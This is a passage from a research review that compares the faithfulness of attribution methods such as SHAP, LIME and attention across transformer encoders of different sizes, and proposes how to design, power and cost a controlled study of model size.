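The closest competing method, AttCAT, uses nearly the same formula without the reference, and CAT omits both the reference and the attention weights. TIS masks groups of tokens and records how the output changes. The table gives the average fall in probability as the top-scored 10% to 90% of tokens are removed, averaged over four sentiment datasets.

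| Method | DistilBERT | BERT-base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.699 |
| TIS | 0.416 | 0.534 | 0.448 |
| AttCAT | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.381 |
| CAT | 0.536 | 0.502 | 0.389 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.300 | 0.389 | 0.235 |
| Attention rollout | 0.276 | 0.319 | 0.203 |

AttCAT did better than TIS on all four datasets with DistilBERT, worse on all four with RoBERTa, and nearly the same with BERT, so the choice among the better methods depends on the encoder. The weakest methods kept their order on average, so a method that does badly on one encoder may well do badly on another.

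DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT-base, so comparing the two is also a rough comparison of sizes. AttCAT scored slightly higher on DistilBERT than on BERT-base, while TIS scored much lower. Researchers who tested only one of these methods could conclude that explanations get better or worse with size, depending on the method.

Contrast-CAT comes first everywhere, but mostly because it selects explanations with almost the same test that is used to score it. It removes each explanation's top-scored tokens, then averages the explanations for which this causes the largest falls in probability. Without this selection step, its average score on BERT-base drops from 0.696 to 0.556, barely ahead of TIS.

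Rankings can also change with the task. On news topics with RoBERTa, plain last-layer attention beat AttCAT, 0.352 to 0.330, although it was well behind on average in the sentiment tests.

### Hate speech and source code

*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) tests SHAP and attention explanations on film reviews and on tweets that might contain hate speech. The researchers masked the five highest-scored tokens and measured the average change in the model's confidence. With SHAP on BERT, the change was 42.7% for reviews and 33.8% for tweets. The change was smaller for tweets with all four encoders and both methods.

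These results deserve little weight. Only 5.8% of the tweets were hate speech, so always answering "not hate" would be 94.2% accurate. The four models' reported accuracies were lower, between 85.1% and 91.3%. The reported F1 scores are impossible with the stated data. At BERT's accuracy of 87.4%, an F1 score averaged equally over the two classes can't exceed about 0.70, but the paper reports 0.859.

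The paper's consistency results have a similar problem. It defines consistency as the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings, which gives one number per model, but it reports separate numbers for SHAP and attention.

Even with sound data, a smaller change on tweets wouldn't show that the explanations were worse, because most of the tweets were harmless. Crothers and colleagues' study has the same problem with harmless Wikipedia comments.

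Source code is harder for methods that remove words, because deleting a bracket or a variable name can leave a program that no longer runs. *WheaCha* (2021) introduced a method for finding the features that code models rely on and applied it to four models, including the encoder CodeBERT. It found that all four relied on simple features of syntax or wording, which some of the most popular attribution methods routinely missed. This is a serious concern for explaining code classifiers, but the result depends on WheaCha having identified the right features.

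In *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) tested their own method, CoScoreX, against six others on four code models. They describe its faithfulness as competitive and stable across models and tasks, particularly on sufficiency. They list their similar datasets and their reliance on masking as limitations. Neither study isolates the effect of model size.

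### How large are these effects next to size?

The table compares several of these changes using Zhao and Aletras's results. Each row gives the change in the average score over their five methods.

| Change | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large, English tasks | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| XLM-R base to XLM-R large, all languages | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| XLM-R base given a French tokenizer, French tasks | +0.14 | +0.31 |
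| Spanish to French, mBERT on sentiment | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Sentiment to sentence inference, mBERT in Spanish | −0.36 | −0.64 |
| mBERT to XLM-R base, Spanish sentiment | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The tokenizer, the task and the model family could all change scores by more than size did, but these are some of the largest effects in the study. They also depend on one another. For example, moving from sentiment to sentence inference in Spanish changed mBERT's comprehensiveness by 0.64 but XLM-R's by only 0.01.

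Task also mattered more than model size in Heyen and colleagues' LIME experiment. On common-sense questions, the comprehensiveness score for the largest DeBERTaV3 model was 0.09 higher than for the smallest, but 0.39 lower than for the same large model on e-SNLI. However, the two tasks may allow different ranges of scores.

Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of RoBERTa-large with Vicuna, a text generator with 13 billion parameters, that also found no clear effect of size on plausibility or faithfulness. The results depended strongly on the dataset and the attribution method.

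## How should a comparison across model sizes be designed?

The tokenizer, the task and the model family can each change explanation scores more than size does, so a test of size must hold all three fixed. It also needs several trained copies of each model and many more texts than the 100 per dataset that some studies have used. Suitable models are publicly available, and a modest version of the experiment would take a few hundred hours on one data-centre GPU.

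### Models that differ mainly in size

Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, released 24 small BERTs, one for each combination of six depths (2 to 12 layers) and four widths (128 to 768). They range from 4.4 million parameters to 110.1 million, the size of BERT-base. Researchers can use this grid to separate the effects of depth and width. For example, the model with 2 layers of width 768 has 39.2 million parameters and the one with 8 layers of width 512 has 41.7 million, so total size can't explain much of any difference between them. However, the series includes no models larger than BERT-base.

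Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite includes encoders in six model shapes, the largest with a billion parameters. *Beyond IceBERT* (Einarsson, 2026) uses the same six shapes for a series of Icelandic encoders.

| Layers | Width | Ettin, all parameters | Ettin, outside the embedding table | Icelandic series, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 256 | 17 million | 4 million | 12 million |
| 10 | 384 | 32 million | 13 million | 25 million |
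| 19 | 512 | 68 million | 42 million | 59 million |
| 22 | 768 | 149 million | 110 million | 136 million |
| 28 | 1024 | 395 million | 343 million | 378 million |
| 28 | 1792 | 1,028 million | 938 million | 1,000 million |

Ettin is the better choice for most studies because the human rationales in the experiments described so far are in English. All six models use the same tokenizer and mix of training data, but the largest was trained on only a third as much text as the others. Weller and colleagues also used a learning rate six times higher for the three smallest models than for the two largest. They saved each model at regular points during training, so researchers can check whether the largest model's shorter training matters. If the 395-million-parameter model's explanations hardly change over the last two thirds of its training, the shorter training probably doesn't matter.

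In the Icelandic series, the amount of training text varies with model size. Einarsson used 80 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on about 80 times as much text as the smallest. *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) presents another recent family, but its models have only 150 to 300 million parameters and differ in language and subject area.

Results should be plotted against the number of parameters outside the embedding table. From the smallest Ettin model to the largest, the total parameter count grows 61-fold, but the count outside the table grows 240-fold.

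### Several copies of each size

With only one classifier per size, researchers can't tell an effect of size from a quirk of one training run. Five fine-tuned copies per size, each with a different random seed, is a reasonable minimum. Researchers should also choose the learning rate separately for each size, since a rate that suits a small encoder may ruin the training of a large one. Einarsson did both, and widened the range of rates until the best one was no longer at the edge. Even so, one failed run out of five gave one of the larger models a very wide confidence interval on an error-detection task. Researchers should report such failures and give results with and without them.

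Copies fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share that model's peculiarities. Ettin and the small BERTs have only one pre-training run per size, while the Icelandic series has two for its three smallest sizes. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. These models can't show a trend with size because they are all the same size, but researchers can use them to measure how much explanations vary between pre-training runs. If explanations from two of these models differ as much as those from a 4-layer and a 12-layer BERT, the difference between the 4-layer and 12-layer models is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

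Sellam and colleagues also provide a way to calculate confidence intervals, the Multi-Bootstrap. For two model sizes, it works like this:

1. From each size's copies, draw the same number again at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw the texts again in the same way, using one draw for both sizes.
3. Calculate the difference between the two average scores.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

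The interval then reflects both the choice of texts and the randomness in training. With only five copies per size, it will be somewhat too narrow.

### How many texts?

Heyen and colleagues explained 100 texts per dataset because LIME takes so much computation. Their standard errors for comprehensiveness were about 0.022, which implies a standard deviation across texts of about 0.022 × √100 = 0.22.

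Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two models at the usual 5% significance level. If the two models explain independent samples of texts, each needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

texts, where σ is the standard deviation. For a difference of 0.03, this gives about 840. With 100 texts, the experiment would detect that difference only about 16% of the time, and the true difference would have to be 0.087 to give an 80% chance.

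Using the same texts for both models reduces the number of texts needed. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the number falls to (1 − r) × 840, which is 420 texts for a correlation of 0.5 and about 170 for 0.8.

More texts can't make up for too few copies. If the average score varies between copies of one model with a standard deviation of τ, and there are m copies per size, the standard error of the difference is roughly

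√(2τ²/m + 2σ²(1 − r)/n).

With τ = 0.02, detecting a difference of 0.03 takes at least seven copies per size, however many texts there are. With τ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, five copies and about 650 texts are enough. These values of τ and r are guesses, but a pilot study on the smallest encoders would estimate them with little compute.

Five methods and three metrics make 15 tests for each pair of models. If size had no effect and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the level by 15 reduces that chance to about 5% but raises the number of independent texts needed from 840 to about 1,530. Naming one main comparison before the experiment and treating the others as exploratory keeps the number at 840.

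### Texts and scores

Researchers should explain each model's predictions on the same texts. They should report results for all the texts and separately for those that every model classifies correctly. On this subset, a small encoder's extra mistakes can't lower the agreement between its explanations and human ones. The subset can't replace the full set, because it contains mostly easy texts.

The set of texts that all six models classify correctly is also much smaller. The accuracy of the Ettin encoders on MNLI ranges from 79.5% to 91.8%, so at most 79.5% of texts can qualify. If the models made their mistakes independently, only 43% would. The real share is probably in between, since hard texts tend to be hard for every model. To allow for the 43% case, a study that needs 420 such texts should start with about 1,000. If the study uses several copies of each model size, it could count a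 text as correct for that size when most copies classify it correctly.

A comparison should add up the scores of a word's pieces so that each word has one score, and its removal tests should remove whole words. If the three pieces of a word score +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, the word scores 0.4, and the total for the text stays the same. Gradient-length scores are never negative, so adding them up favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. For this method, the comparison should also repeat the analysis using each word's highest-scored piece to see whether this changes the results.

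Each model also needs its own random baseline, the average score of many random rankings. In *M4*, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, removing pixels from an image classifier's input in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.599, compared with 0.628 for Grad-CAM and 0.709 for Integrated Gradients. Without the baseline, readers couldn't tell that Grad-CAM scored only 0.029 above random.

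If the study also computes the upper limit used in normalised AOPC, it can place each method between random and best:

(method − random) / (best − random).

On the RoBERTa classifier that Zhou and Shah tested, LIME scores (0.68 − 0.22) / (0.74 − 0.22) = 0.88. An alternative that takes less compute is the removal gap, which is comprehensiveness minus lowest-first sufficiency. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the expected gap for random scores is zero on every model. In Li and colleagues' test, the gap was 0.008 for random scores and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. The largest possible gap still differs between models.

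Unnatural inputs remain a problem for all of these scores. Fine-tuning every copy partly on masked text is the most practical remedy, because the study has to fine-tune the models anyway.

### What existing toolkits measure

Software can automate much of this work. The Python library *ferret* runs gradient methods, LIME and SHAP on classifiers from Hugging Face and scores the explanations. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) describe its first version. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a similar library with eight methods. The table shows how many metrics each library has for each property.

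| Property | ferret | EvalxNLP | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Agreement with people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Complexity (how evenly the scores are spread over words) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Robustness to edits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement between training runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A study of model size would therefore have to add its own tests for the last two rows and change some defaults. In its hate-speech data, ferret treats every piece of a marked word as marked. If people mark two words and the tokenizer splits only one of them, into three pieces, a method that finds only the split word has a recall of 3/4 counted by pieces but 1/2 counted by words. EvalxNLP uses partial masking for two of its faithfulness metrics, but partial masking barely separated the methods in some of Zhao and Aletras's results.

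The toolkits' demonstrations are poor templates for a study. Attanasio and colleagues compare methods on only ten hate speech texts. If scores vary as much there as in Heyen and colleagues' experiment, ten independent texts per method are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 or more. Dhaini and colleagues use a whole dataset of film reviews but test only one model, an XLM-R base. In their test, DeepLIFT's explanations were the most faithful, Integrated Gradients' the simplest and SHAP's the closest to people's.

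M4's text models include DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, which makes it look like the best fit for questions about size, but its overall scores only show how methods compare with each other on the same model. M4 standardises the scores within each model before adding them up, so the six methods' scores sum to zero on every model. LIME, for example, scores 1.0 on DistilBERT, 0.3 on BERT-base and 3.5 on BERT-large. The jump shows that LIME went from fifth place to first among these methods, which could be because it became more faithful or because the others became less so.

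One of M4's metrics is also unsuitable for comparing sizes. It measures how closely a model's explanation matches the average explanation across several models. A large encoder that relied on different words than the other models did would score badly even if its explanation were perfect.

The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose covers different ground. Its ten items ask researchers to state, among other things:

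- which output they explain, such as a probability or a raw class score
- whether the scores belong to tokens or words
- what stands in for a missing word
- how many samples and which random seeds they used
- whether the explanations change when the model's weights are randomised
- at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric.

These items cover several of the settings missing from the five-encoder study. The randomisation check is also useful for choosing methods. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, one of the eight methods in EvalxNLP, failed it in earlier work. However, they wrote the checklist for studies that use attribution methods in general, and none of its items require several trained copies, a minimum number of texts or a random floor for each model.

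### Instead of one combined score

Averaging several metrics can hide how each one changes with model size. If a larger encoder's explanations score 0.05 higher on faithfulness and 0.05 lower on stability, the average stays the same, much as LIME's combined score did in the five-encoder study. Even closely related metrics can disagree. Across Li and colleagues' models and methods, the correlation between comprehensiveness and the removal gap was only 0.29, although comprehensiveness is one of the two parts of the gap.

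Each metric should have its own curve, with model size on the horizontal axis, a point for each trained copy, and a line marking the random floor. Readers can then see whether faithfulness rises with size while stability falls, and whether the copies differ too much to tell.

For choosing between methods, a study can report the set of methods that no other method beats. One method beats another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Yin and colleagues' results for BERT on SST-2, given earlier, make a good example:

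| Method | Stability | Comprehensiveness | Average | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | No |

The average ranks gradient length first and LIME fourth, mainly because stability varies more than comprehensiveness. The set excludes only gradient times input, which is worse than every other method on both metrics. The choice among the remaining four depends on how much stability a user would give up for faithfulness, which can't be determined from the data.

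The set can also change with model size. On the five-encoder study's IMDB results, it contains LIME, LRP, attention and gradient times input for TinyBERT, but only the first three for DeBERTa. This result doesn't depend on how the metrics are weighted, but it does depend on which metrics are included, because attention stays in the set only through its robustness and consistency scores, and the formulas for both metrics favour it. Small differences can also move a method in or out of the set, so a study should report how often each method belongs to it across bootstrap resamples of the copies and texts.

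### What would it cost?

Suppose a study fine-tunes five copies of each Ettin encoder on e-SNLI, which has human rationales, and explains 1,000 sentence pairs of about 30 words, or 40 tokens. Edin and colleagues' timings suggest that an A100 GPU can run BERT-base on about 50,000 texts of 100 words per minute, or roughly 125,000 of these shorter pairs. Outside their embedding tables, the six Ettin encoders together have 17 times as many parameters as BERT-base. If time grows in proportion to those parameters, the costs are:

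| Step | Passes per text and copy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on partly masked text, including a search over four learning rates | – | 180 |
| LIME | 5,000 | 56 |
| KernelSHAP | 5,000 | 56 |
| Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LRP | 190 | 2 |
| Removal tests for six methods and 20 random orders | 960 | 11 |
| Limits for normalised AOPC, with a beam of five | 4,500 | 51 |
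| Explaining one edited version of each text, for robustness | 10,190 | 115 |

The total is about 470 GPU-hours, or a little under $1,000 if a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, for example because small models use a GPU less efficiently than large ones, or because some texts may need a wider beam. By comparison, Sellam and colleagues estimate about 208 GPU-hours of fine-tuning experiments for each of their 25 BERTs.

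The largest Ettin encoder accounts for about 65% of the compute time. Leaving it out would cut the total to about 165 hours and remove the only model with shorter training, but the largest remaining model would have 395 million parameters.
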